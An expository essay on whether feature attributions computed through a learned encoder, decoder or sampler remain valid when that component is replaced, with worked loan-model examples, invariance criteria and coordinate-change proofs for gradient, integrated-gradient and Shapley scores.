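# Whether feature attributions survive a change in the latent space they are computed in

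## Latent-space explanations and their replaceable parts

Feature attribution methods explain single outputs of a machine-learning model, such as a bank model's refusal of a loan or an image classifier's label of "husky" for a photograph. They score each feature by how much it contributed to the output. In the simplest case, the features are the model's raw inputs, such as the fields of the loan application or the pixels of the photograph. But a photograph has many thousands of pixels, and a high score on any one of them means little to a human reader. Many methods therefore add a second learned component, which either compresses the input into a shorter vector or produces realistic alternatives to compare it with. The space of these shorter vectors is called a latent space, and each coordinate of a vector is a latent.

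The second component is separate from the model being explained. It has its own training data, architecture and random seed, and somebody could train a different one that does the job equally well. If replacing the component changes the scores while the bank's model stays the same, readers need to know how much of the explanation came from the model and how much from the component.

### The parts

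The model being explained, $f$, takes an input $x$ and returns a number, such as a probability of default. An encoder $E$ is a learned map from an input to a latent vector $z = E(x)$. Some encoders instead take a model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. A decoder $G$ is a learned map from a latent vector back to an input or an activation. A sampler is a learned generative model that supplies comparison cases. For example, given an application with the income field blanked out, it fills in plausible incomes. The attribution rule is the formula that turns outputs of $f$ into scores. A replacement substitutes a different encoder (usually along with a different decoder) or a different sampler, and leaves $f$ and the attribution rule unchanged.

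Most of the encoders in this literature come from autoencoders. An autoencoder is an encoder $E$ and a decoder $G$ trained together so that $G(E(x))$ is close to $x$. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which *Independently Controllable Features* (Bengio, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) writes as $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - G(E(x))\rVert^2$. The latent vector usually has far fewer coordinates than the input, so the pair can reach a low error only by compressing the data efficiently.

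A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), adds probability to this scheme. Its encoder returns a distribution over latent vectors instead of a single one, and its decoder returns a distribution over inputs. The designer also fixes a prior, a distribution that the latents should follow overall, usually a standard Gaussian. The review *Generative Modeling* (2025) treats the Gaussian prior as a modelling convention and the VAE as a nonlinear form of factor analysis. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that training a VAE differs from training a plain autoencoder only by adding noise in the middle layer and a penalty for straying from the prior. Because of the prior, a VAE can also generate new examples by decoding randomly drawn latent vectors.

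A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes the activations of another model, typically a language model, as a few active latents out of a very large number. One SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), trained on GPT-2 activations, had 131,072 latents, of which 32 were active at a time. An SAE compresses by limiting the number of active latents, not by shortening the vector.

### Four attribution rules

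All four rules compare the output at $x$ with the output at a reference point called the baseline, written $x'$. The baseline might be a black image for an image classifier, or the average applicant for a loan model. The formulas below use input features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. They also apply to latent features, with $z$ in place of $x$ and $f(G(z))$ in place of $f(x)$.

**Gradient times displacement** multiplies the slope of the output at $x$ by the distance from the baseline:

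$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

With a baseline of zero, this is gradient × input. It takes little compute, which matters when there are 131,072 latents to score. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* sorts latents by activation times gradient, using a handwritten prompt and tokens chosen to count for and against a behaviour. This method quickly found a latent for profanity. Clamping it to negative values made the model swear much less, though the model still copied some profanity from the prompt.

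The rule can mislead for large changes because it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the feature receives zero attribution even though it alone produced the change in output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports the same limit in measurements on SAE latents. Gradient scores closely matched the measured effect of a small push along a latent's direction. When the push was scaled to the latent's largest observed activation, the scores still had the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, they were badly wrong in most cases.

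**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed as the remedy, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the displacement of 2 gives the feature the full credit of 1. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

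**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the features join one at a time, in random order. A feature's score is the average change in output at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and the value function $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The formula does not specify how to handle the unknown features when a model cannot run on a partial input. One option is to set them to their baseline values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values through the conditional expectation $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average output over all inputs that agree with $x$ on the known features. Computing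 it requires plausible values for the missing features given the known ones, which a learned sampler can supply. The common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent and draw the missing values from the training data. An exact calculation also needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is impractical for much more than 20 features and is one reason to score a dozen latents instead of ten thousand pixels.

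**LIME** fits a simple model around the input and reads the scores off it. In the original version, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the features are on/off switches $b_i$ for words or for patches of an image. The method switches random subsets off, records $f(u)$ for each altered input $u$, and fits a linear surrogate $g(b) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i b_i$ by weighted least squares:

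$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{u} e^{-D(x,u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\bigl(f(u) - g(b)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

$D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight decreases with that distance, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of non-zero coefficients small. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores. Learned components can be used both to generate the altered inputs and to compute the distance.

Completeness is the requirement that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output:

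$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Completeness matters most where the model's output itself has consequences. Sundararajan and his co-authors mention a model that sets insurance premiums, where a customer could expect the listed reasons to add up to the difference in price. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Shapley values satisfy it with $v(\emptyset)$ as the baseline output, which for SHAP is the model's average prediction. Gradient times displacement is guaranteed to satisfy it only for linear models. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, list LIME among the complete methods, with a baseline output of zero, whereas Lundberg and Lee argue that its hand-picked weights break completeness, or a related property called consistency, or both. LIME's formula supports Lundberg and Lee, since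 a weighted regression need not reproduce $f(x)$ exactly.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values give each feature one half. The division also depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. From $(1,0)$, it returns $(0,1)$ because only the second feature changes. Both attributions sum to 1, and the model and its output are the same in both cases.

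Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, which found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They conclude that a disagreement between two explanations is informative about the model only to the extent that the explanations share a value function, baseline, path and set of perturbations. A learned encoder or sampler can determine any of these, so even two explanations that use the same rule may differ in them.

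### Three roles for a latent space

An explanation of a face classifier can score age, glasses and hair colour instead of pixels. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, produced such explanations by applying Shapley values to $f(G(z))$, where $G$ decodes the latents $z$ into an input for the classifier $f$. The replaceable part is the encoder and decoder or, in their face experiment, a network that edits named attributes of a picture directly. Replacing this part can change which features are scored. In their experiment on handwritten digits, one latent mixed the thickness of the stroke with the size of the hole in the digit, so no attribution rule could have separated the two.

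Because every calculation passes through $G$, a complete attribution rule returns scores that sum to $f(G(z)) - f(G(z'))$, where $z'$ is the latent baseline. The scores therefore explain the output for the reconstruction, $f(G(E(x)))$, which may differ from $f(x)$. If the decoder blurs a photograph enough, the classifier may assign the reconstruction to another class. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, call agreement between the two classes label stability, and they adjusted the training of their VAE to favour it. Two autoencoders with the same average reconstruction error can still differ in whether they preserve the predicted class for a particular applicant or photograph.

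**The latent space only supplies comparisons.** Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and the explanation scores the fields of the application form, which are income, existing debt and deposit. To find out what the model would have returned without knowing the income, the method draws plausible incomes from a sampler and averages the model's outputs. The sampler can be replaced, but the explanation the applicant sees contains no latents. Path methods can work the same way. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) uses a VAE to define the path for a method similar to integrated gradients. The path is a straight line in latent space, which the decoder turns into a sequence of images, and the method assigns credit to pixels. Replacing the VAE changes the images along the path, but the scored features are still pixels.

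Some methods combine this role with the previous one. Vlassopoulos and colleagues use a VAE to measure which cases lie close to the one being explained and to generate artificial neighbours. They assign importance to attributes named by the user, such as "smiling", which a small classifier predicts from the latents. A new VAE would change both the neighbours and the predicted attributes.

Sometimes the latent representation is itself what needs explaining. For example, a photo library groups similar pictures by their latent vectors, and a user wants to know which parts of a picture placed it in its group. The explanation is then of the encoder's output rather than a loan decision or class label. Crabbé and van der Schaar extended the usual rules to this case. The encoder is the only replaceable part, but it is also the model being explained, so replacing it changes what is being explained.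 They compared encoders trained on handwritten digits for four different tasks (reconstruction, noise removal, filling in missing parts and classification), and the pixel scores of any two correlated at only 0.31 to 0.44. Because the tasks differed, these figures do not measure how much the scores would change if someone retrained an encoder on the same task.

### Two teams and one loan model

Suppose two teams explain the same loan model's output for the same applicant, whose file includes two years of bank transactions. Each team trains an autoencoder with two latents. Team A's latents happen to track income, $z_1$, and savings, $z_2$, on a scale where the average applicant is at zero. The model's output is $2z_1$. The applicant is at $(3, 1)$, where the output is 6, compared with 0 at the baseline. Team A reports scores of 6 for income and 0 for savings.

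Team B's encoder outputs the sum and the difference of the same two quantities, $w_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $w_2 = z_1 - z_2$. Its decoder recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ and then reconstructs each file exactly as Team A's does, so the reconstruction errors are identical. In Team B's coordinates, the output $2z_1$ is $w_1 + w_2$, and the applicant is at $(4, 2)$. Team B reports scores of 4 and 2.

The choice of attribution rule does not explain the difference. The function is linear in both sets of latents, so gradient times displacement, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same scores within each team when the average applicant is the baseline. LIME does too if it switches latents to that baseline and fits without a penalty. Each team's scores sum to 6. The example is not contrived, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, one can add any invertible map after an encoder and its inverse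 before the decoder without changing the reconstruction error. Even the simplest autoencoders have this freedom. *Autoencoder Node Saliency* (2017) notes that a linear autoencoder resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, but that its latents need not line up with those directions or be at right angles to each other.

The applicant asks whether her savings counted. Team A says no. Team B has no separate latent for savings, but two of its latents include them, and both have positive scores. Both teams are explaining the same loan model, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Their disagreement leaves open whether either set of scores describes the loan model itself or only the loan model combined with a particular autoencoder.

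## What it means for an explanation to stay valid after a replacement

Team A gave the loan applicant scores of 6 for income and 0 for savings. Team B gave her 4 for the sum of income and savings and 2 for the difference. Whether the explanation stayed valid when one autoencoder replaced the other depends on what has to stay the same. At least five standards are possible, ranging roughly from strict to loose.

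### Five readings

**Identical scores** means that every feature $i$ has the same score before and after the replacement, so $\phi'_i = \phi_i$, where $\phi$ is the old scores and $\phi'$ the new ones. This is a natural requirement when only the sampler changes, because income and debt are still the same fields. For latents, it makes sense only if each new latent means the same thing as the old latent in the same position. A third team whose latents are income and the sum of income and savings would report 6 and 0, as Team A does, but its 0 would be the score for that sum.

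**Equivariance** allows the scores to change, but only by a known rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) defines it for a transformation $g$ of the input. An explanation $e$ is invariant if $e(gx) = e(x)$, and equivariant if $e(gx) = g'e(x)$, where $g'$ is the matching transformation of the explanation. The paper's example is a model that detects an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs in an electrocardiogram. If the recording is shifted in time, the highlighted stretch should shift with it (equivariance), while a list of the most influential training examples should not change (invariance). When the encoder changes, the transformation acts on the latents, so that $E'(x) = T(E(x))$ for a known $T$, and the new scores must follow from the old ones by a rule that depends only on $T$.

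Teams A and B fail this requirement even though the $T$ that connects them is known. Another applicant has the same income of 3 but average savings, and so sits at $(3, 0)$ in Team A's latents. Team A again reports 6 and 0, but Team B now reports 3 and 3 instead of 4 and 2. Since the same Team A scores can correspond to different Team B scores, no rule can convert Team A's scores to Team B's using the scores alone.

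**Agreement in a shared space** means that the two teams' scores differ by less than some tolerance once both are translated into features they have in common, such as the fields of the form or a list of named concepts. Team B's score of 4 is for the sum, to which the applicant's income contributes 3 and her savings 1. Its score of 2 is for the difference, to which income contributes 3 and savings −1. Adding these up gives 6 for income and 0 for savings, as Team A reported. This translation uses the applicant's latent values as well as her scores, and it relies on Team B knowing what its latents consist of. With a real encoder, the translation usually needs another learned component, such as the small classifier that Vlassopoulos and colleagues used to predict "smiling" from latents, and someone could replace that component too.

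**The same effect under intervention** means that the explanations agree on what happens to $f$ when someone changes the quantities they name. Team A's 6 means the output falls by 6 if income drops to the average and savings stay put. Team B's 4 means the output falls by 4 if the sum drops to its average and the difference stays at 2. In Team A's terms, Team B's change moves income from 3 to 1 and savings from 1 to −1. At 2 points of output per unit of income, Team A also expects a fall of 4. The teams describe different changes, but they agree about the effect of any change both can describe. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such an experiment can support. If replacing a language model's activations at some layer makes it refuse a request, the researcher may conclude that intervening there changes refusals under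 the tested conditions. The result does not establish that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, so a rival explanation could pass the same kind of test.

**The same practical conclusion** is the loosest reading. It requires only that the user of the explanation do the same thing, such as give the applicant the same advice or clear the model of using a prohibited attribute. Team A would advise her to raise her income. Someone who saw only Team B's two positive scores might also advise her to save more, although extra savings would raise the sum and lower the difference by the same amount, leaving the output unchanged.

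*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) combines two of these readings. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. The paper separates the procedure that computes something, such as a direction, from the claim that a researcher finally makes about it. The procedure should be equivariant and the claim invariant, which together guarantee the same conclusion in every permitted set of coordinates. For the loan model, "the applicant's output exceeds the average applicant's by 6" is an invariant claim, while "the first latent scored 6" is not.

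### Hard cases

Suppose that Team A retrains its autoencoder and the new one puts savings first and income second. The scores become 0 and 6. They no longer match position by position, but the explanation is still valid on every other reading once somebody notices the swap. Such swaps are expected. Yao and colleagues point out that a sparsity penalty, the term in a sparse autoencoder's training that favours few active latents, rules out most ways of mixing the latents but does not fix their order or signs. Requiring identical scores is therefore too strict until someone has matched the old latents to the new ones.

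A latent that splits in two causes more trouble. Suppose the new encoder divides income into salary and rent received, and the applicant's 3 units of income consist of 2 and 1. Her scores are now 4 for salary, 2 for rent and 0 for savings. Adding the first two recovers the old 6, but the 6 does not determine the 4 and the 2, whereas Crabbé and van der Schaar define equivariance for invertible transformations. If the model is not linear, the new scores may not even add up to the old one. For example, a model might return 6 if income is at least 3 and savings are at least 1, and 0 otherwise. With two features, both are necessary and each gets a Shapley value of 3. After the split, salary, rent and savings are all necessary and each gets 2, so income's total rises from 3 to 4 and the score for savings falls from 3 to 2.

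The practical conclusion can also change, even for a linear model. If savings had scored 5, a letter listing only the largest reason would have given income, at 6, before the split and savings after it. Intervening on total income has the same effect on $f$ in both cases, so the intervention reading is the most stable one here.

Suppose the new encoder keeps savings and account age but drops income, the decisive feature, so the decoder fills in an average income for everybody. The output for the reconstructed file is now 0 instead of 6, and all the scores are 0. Each score is correct for its feature, because savings and account age do not affect the loan model. A test that intervenes only on the named features would therefore find nothing wrong.

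We also need to check the converse, that changes which leave the named features alone leave the output alone. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes this a basic requirement, counting a prediction as interpretable to a person only if it stays the same whenever the concepts that the person shares with the model stay the same. The new encoder fails this check because two applicants with equal savings and equally old accounts can have different incomes and different outputs. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) similarly requires a representation to hold all and only the information relevant to the prediction, and notes that ordinary feature attribution does not guarantee that such a representation exists. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines a "lossless" latent space relative to a particular task, so an encoder could be adequate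 for explaining a fraud detector and useless for explaining a loan model. If the scores collapse because the new encoder leaves out information the task needs, the replacement is at fault, and the old explanation may have been good.

A constant explanation has the opposite problem. A program that prints "income: 6" for every applicant and every model would pass any test of invariance, since no encoder could alter its output, but that output would carry no information about $f$. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their conditions can always be satisfied by weakening the claim or permitting fewer transformations. They therefore judge the strength of a claim by the largest group of transformations under which it holds. This measure shows when a researcher has permitted too few transformations, but it does not rule out the constant program, whose claim holds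 under all of them.

A separate test must show that the explanation depends on $f$. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes the usual test, which comes from Adebayo and colleagues (2018). The tester randomises the weights of the explained network, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. If they look the same, the explanation is probably generic. A valid explanation should therefore change with the model but not with the encoder.

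Finally, explanations from two encoders can match because both encoders contain the same error. Suppose two teams train on the files of past customers, and nearly all the high earners in those files owned homes. Each encoder learns a single "prosperity" latent that rises with income and home ownership together, and both teams report that prosperity scored 6. The explanations match on every reading, although the loan model uses income alone. Intervening through either decoder would not reveal the error, because each decoder changes both fields together. To detect it, someone would have to edit one field of the file directly.

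Joshi and colleagues describe the same obstacle in language models, where nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without examples in which one changes and the other does not. Shared training sets are also common. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) review 80 papers on how developers' choices affect models and warn that following convention leads separate developers to models that behave alike. Agreement between two encoders is good evidence only to the extent that the encoders could have turned out differently.

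### The argument for demanding invariance

An explanation of why the applicant was refused is a claim about the loan model $f$. Replacing the autoencoder $E$ with another autoencoder $E'$ doesn't change $f$. If the explanation $e$ for applicant $x$ changes anyway, so that $e(f, x, E) \neq e(f, x, E')$, then it depends on something besides $f$ and $x$.

The inference is hard to dispute once one allows for sampling noise, since a method that draws random samples can return different scores on a rerun with the same encoder. The disagreement is about the premise that people offer explanations as claims about $f$ alone.

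Yao and colleagues defend the corresponding principle for measurements inside a network. If a change of internal coordinates alters a measured quantity but none of the model's outputs, that quantity is a property of the coordinates, not the model. For example, a language model's attention mechanism compares two tokens by taking the dot product of one token's "query" vector and the other's "key" vector. Multiplying the second coordinate of every key by 10 and dividing the second coordinate of every query by 10 leaves all the dot products, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. But the cosine similarity between the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ falls from 0.71 to 0.10. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosine similarity of their keys, so it can discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not question that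 KeyDiff works, but for this reason they object to using those cosines to explain the computation.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) uses the same freedom as a controlled experiment. The input and output are both fixed, so any change in a statistic comes from the change in hidden coordinates. Replacing an encoder is a similar experiment with a weaker control, because a retrained encoder is seldom an exact re-description of the old one. It may have lost information or mixed things that used to be separate. A change in the scores shows that they depend on the encoder, but finding out why takes further work.

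### Objections to the demand

Every explanation uses some vocabulary and some contrast. Sundararajan and colleagues justify baselines by arguing that people who blame a cause implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Changing the comparison can properly change the answer. For example, a new sampler may replace the question "Why was she refused, compared with the average applicant?" with "Why was she refused, compared with other people who have her savings?" Which contrast Shapley values should use is disputed. Similarly, Team A and Team B give true answers in different terms.

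Joshi and colleagues support this objection with an analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. An observer can't distinguish them by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but can do so with a magnet. Similarly, what an investigator can learn about a model depends on how they can interact with it, and the evidence identifies a class of explanations that they can't tell apart through those interactions. Yao and colleagues argue for invariance, but they also accept that claims about different kinds of mathematical object may both be correct without supporting each other.

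The objection defeats the demand for identical scores, but two true explanations of the same model still cannot make conflicting predictions about the same change to the same file. If Team A's explanation implied that an extra unit of savings would leave the output unchanged and Team B's implied that it would add 2, one of them would be wrong, even if the teams described the file in different terms. Anyone who defends an explanation as relative must also state what it is relative to. Instead of "your income counted for 6", the bank would have to write "your income counted for 6 when we describe your file with this autoencoder and compare you with the average applicant".

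Yao and colleagues respond similarly to a related objection, that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model we actually have. They agree, and add that researchers must show the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general.

People with a practical aim may ask only that an explanation lead to the same practical conclusion after a replacement, but success in one setting does not show when a method will stop working. Joshi and colleagues grant that methods without guarantees have had real successes. Concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve, and adding a vector to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. But they also cite classifiers that read a concept accurately from a model's activations, while steering along the same direction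 fails to change the model's behaviour reliably. In other cases they cite, disabling a circuit, a group of the model's internal components, suppresses a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit proves brittle on different data.

The remaining objection is that the encoder may be part of the model. If the bank's loan model took an encoder's latents as input, the encoder would be part of $f$. Replacing it would produce a different model, and the explanation should then be allowed to change. One can check by removing the encoder, since a model that needs latents as input will no longer run. The bank's model still returns a probability without Team A's autoencoder, which exists only for the explanation.

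### Four tests that resemble a replacement

Several established tests also ask whether an explanation changes when it should not. They differ from a replacement in what the tester changes.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The encoder or sampler | $f$, the input and the attribution rule |
| Implementation invariance | The network that computes the function | The function, the input and the whole explanation setup |
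| Input-shift test | The numbers that encode the input, with the network adjusted to match | The output for each example |
| Robustness to changed inputs | The input | $f$ and the explanation setup |
| Comparison of equally accurate models | The model, often including some of its outputs | The task and the approximate accuracy |

**Implementation invariance** is an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed along with integrated gradients. It requires identical attributions for two networks that are functionally equivalent, meaning that they return the same output for every input, even if their internals differ. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training can arrive at different settings that compute the same function, and it would be undesirable for the explanation to depend on which. Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative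 whatever the intermediate steps. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation can violate it because they pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences.

The axiom of implementation invariance does not cover a change of encoder or sampler. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) are explicit about this in *Causal Integrated Gradients*. Their method credits a feature for its effects through other features, and it needs a causal graph and a learned surrogate that predicts each feature from its causes. They prove implementation invariance provided the graph and the surrogate's predictions stay fixed. They add that this condition is what the axiom means, and that changing the graph or the mechanisms "is meant to change attributions".

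Attributions can depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, let $x_1$ be a cause of $x_2$, and let the surrogate predict $x_2$ as $c\,x_1$. Between the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the formula from Michiels and colleagues gives $c$ to $x_1$ and $1 - c$ to $x_2$. The two features get equal credit when $c = 0.5$, but $x_1$ gets four times as much as $x_2$ when $c = 0.8$. The scores sum to 1 in both cases. Michiels and colleagues prove that the scores have the correct sum for any differentiable surrogate, accurate or not, so checking completeness cannot identify a poor one.

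*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) introduced the **input-shift test**. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network by adjusting the first-layer biases to compensate, using $b_2 = b_1 - w^{\top}m$ for a shift $m$. The two networks have the same weights, give the same output for every digit, and are 98.3% accurate. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient × input differed because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, which the shift changes. For example, a background pixel with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0 in the original encoding and −0.5 in the shifted one.

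Whether integrated gradients passed the test depended on its baseline. An all-zero baseline failed because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. A baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the data passed because it moved with the shift, but it failed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern, which then appeared in the explanation. The test also differs from implementation invariance, an axiom about functionally equivalent networks. The two networks here are not functionally equivalent, since they respond differently to the same raw numbers, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline can fail the test and still satisfy the axiom. An input shift is much simpler than a replaced encoder because the tester knows exactly how the old and new coordinates correspond and can reverse the change.

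Most research on the robustness of explanations varies the input and keeps the encoder fixed. Crabbé and van der Schaar score a method by averaging the similarity of its explanations over all transformations that leave the model's output unchanged, such as shifts of an electrocardiogram. Other researchers they cite searched for imperceptible changes to an image that alter the explanation but barely change the prediction. An explanation could do well on all such tests with one encoder and still give quite different scores with another.

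**Disagreement among equally accurate models** is the easiest of these to confuse with a replacement, because both often involve retraining something with a new seed. Researchers call a group of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. Ganesh and colleagues cite many studies in which models from the same set produce conflicting feature attributions.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared how three sources of randomness in training affect which features score highest. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying only the initial weights in one pool, only the order of the training data in another and only the dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) in a third. They then counted the top-scoring features shared by pairs of networks that predicted the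 same class for the same input. Varying the initial weights generally gave less overlap than varying the data order or the dropout, although the differences were smaller on images than on tables of data.

In that experiment each network is a separate $f$. At least two of the similarly accurate networks predicted different classes for up to about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Even when two networks predict the same class, they may have used different features, in which case their conflicting attributions would both be accurate. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove this, since attribution scores are not conclusive evidence about a network's internal mechanism. When only the encoder or sampler has a new seed, a difference between loan models cannot explain the conflict.

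## Which attributions change when the latent coordinates change

The easiest replacement to analyse changes only the coordinates of the latent space. The new encoder and decoder reconstruct every input exactly as the old ones did, so any change in the attribution scores must come from the coordinates. Retraining often changes more than the coordinates, but an attribution rule that fails in this simple case would also fail after any retraining that produced the same change.

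### Gradients, displacements and their products

Write $h(z) = f(G(z))$ for the explained model's output as a function of the latents. Suppose new latents $w$ satisfy $z = Aw$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The new decoder converts $w$ back to $z$ and then decodes as before, so $G'(w) = G(Aw)$, and the output in the new coordinates is $\tilde h(w) = h(Aw)$. The chain rule gives the new gradient, and inverting $A$ gives the new displacement from the baseline:

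$$\nabla_w \tilde h = A^{\top}\nabla_z h, \qquad w - w' = A^{-1}(z - z').$$

Gradient times displacement multiplies these two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The sum of the products is the same for every $A$, because the matrices cancel:

$$(A^{\top}\nabla_z h)^{\top}A^{-1}(z-z') = (\nabla_z h)^{\top}(z-z').$$

The individual products can change when the latent coordinates change. Take $h = 3z_1 + z_2$ at the point $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, where the scores are 3 and 1. Let the new latents be $w_1 = (z_1+z_2)/2$ and $w_2 = (z_1-z_2)/2$. Then $z_1 = w_1 + w_2$ and $z_2 = w_1 - w_2$, so the function becomes $4w_1 + 2w_2$ and the point becomes $(1,0)$. The scores are now 4 and 0. The second latent scores 0 because its value at this input equals its baseline value, even though the output rises by 2 for each unit increase in it. Team B used these latents for the loan model, apart from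 a factor of two.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores here and follows the same transformation rule in general. A straight line in $z$ is also a straight line in $w$, so the change of coordinates multiplies the average gradient along the line by $A^{\top}$ and the displacement by $A^{-1}$.

As with Teams A and B, the old scores alone do not determine the new ones. If a team also published its gradient and displacement, anyone who knows $A$ could compute the scores for the new latents.

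For an individual score to survive, $A$ has to be very simple. With $g$ for the gradient and $\Delta$ for the displacement in the old latents, the new score of latent $j$ is

$$\phi'_j = \sum_{i,k} A_{ij}\,(A^{-1})_{jk}\,g_i\,\Delta_k.$$

For a new score to equal one old score, $g_m\Delta_m$, for every gradient and displacement, all its other terms must vanish. Each column of $A$ must therefore have a single non-zero entry, so $A$ can only reorder and rescale the latents. Any $A$ that mixes two latents changes the scores for some function and input.

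A different attribution rule would not help unless it gave up a basic property. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) proves that, for sums of one-variable functions, only one method satisfies completeness, additivity (the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores) and the dummy axiom (a variable that the function ignores scores zero). Both $3z_1 + z_2$ and $4w_1 + 2w_2$ are such sums, so every rule with those properties must return $(3,1)$ for the first and $(4,0)$ for the second. A rule that always split the total equally would return $(2,2)$ both times, but it would also credit latents that have no effect on the model.

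This argument does not rely on the stronger uniqueness claim in the original paper on integrated gradients, which is false. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy their main axioms. They took this result from research on sharing costs among customers. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that this research assumes costs never fall as demand rises and no customer's share is negative, whereas a neural network's output can fall as its inputs rise and its attribution scores can be negative. They give a counterexample and restore the claim by adding another axiom.

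### Changes made one axis at a time

Many changes to the latent coordinates don't mix the latents. A new encoder may list them in another order, measure them in other units, or return the square of a quantity that the old encoder returned directly. Attribution rules differ in which of these changes leave each latent's score the same.

| Rule | Reordering | Rescaling single latents | Bending single latents | Mixing latents |
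|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alone | Survives | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Gradient times displacement | Survives | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients | Survives | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Shapley values with a fixed baseline | Survives | Survives | Survives | Changes |

The gradient alone depends on units. If a new encoder divides a latent by 10, the gradient for that latent grows tenfold, so one can rank latents with non-zero gradients in any order by choosing their units. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves a similar result for a network's own components, such as attention heads. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement removes this dependence, because the displacement shrinks tenfold.

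Sun and Sundararajan define affine scale invariance as the requirement that every attribution stay the same when a variable $r_j$ is replaced by $c\,r_j + d$ and the function is rewritten to match, as when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. They argue that the requirement matters most for quantities with no natural unit or zero point, and most latents have neither. Their definition uses positive $c$, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) allows any non-zero $c$, so it also covers a latent whose sign flips.

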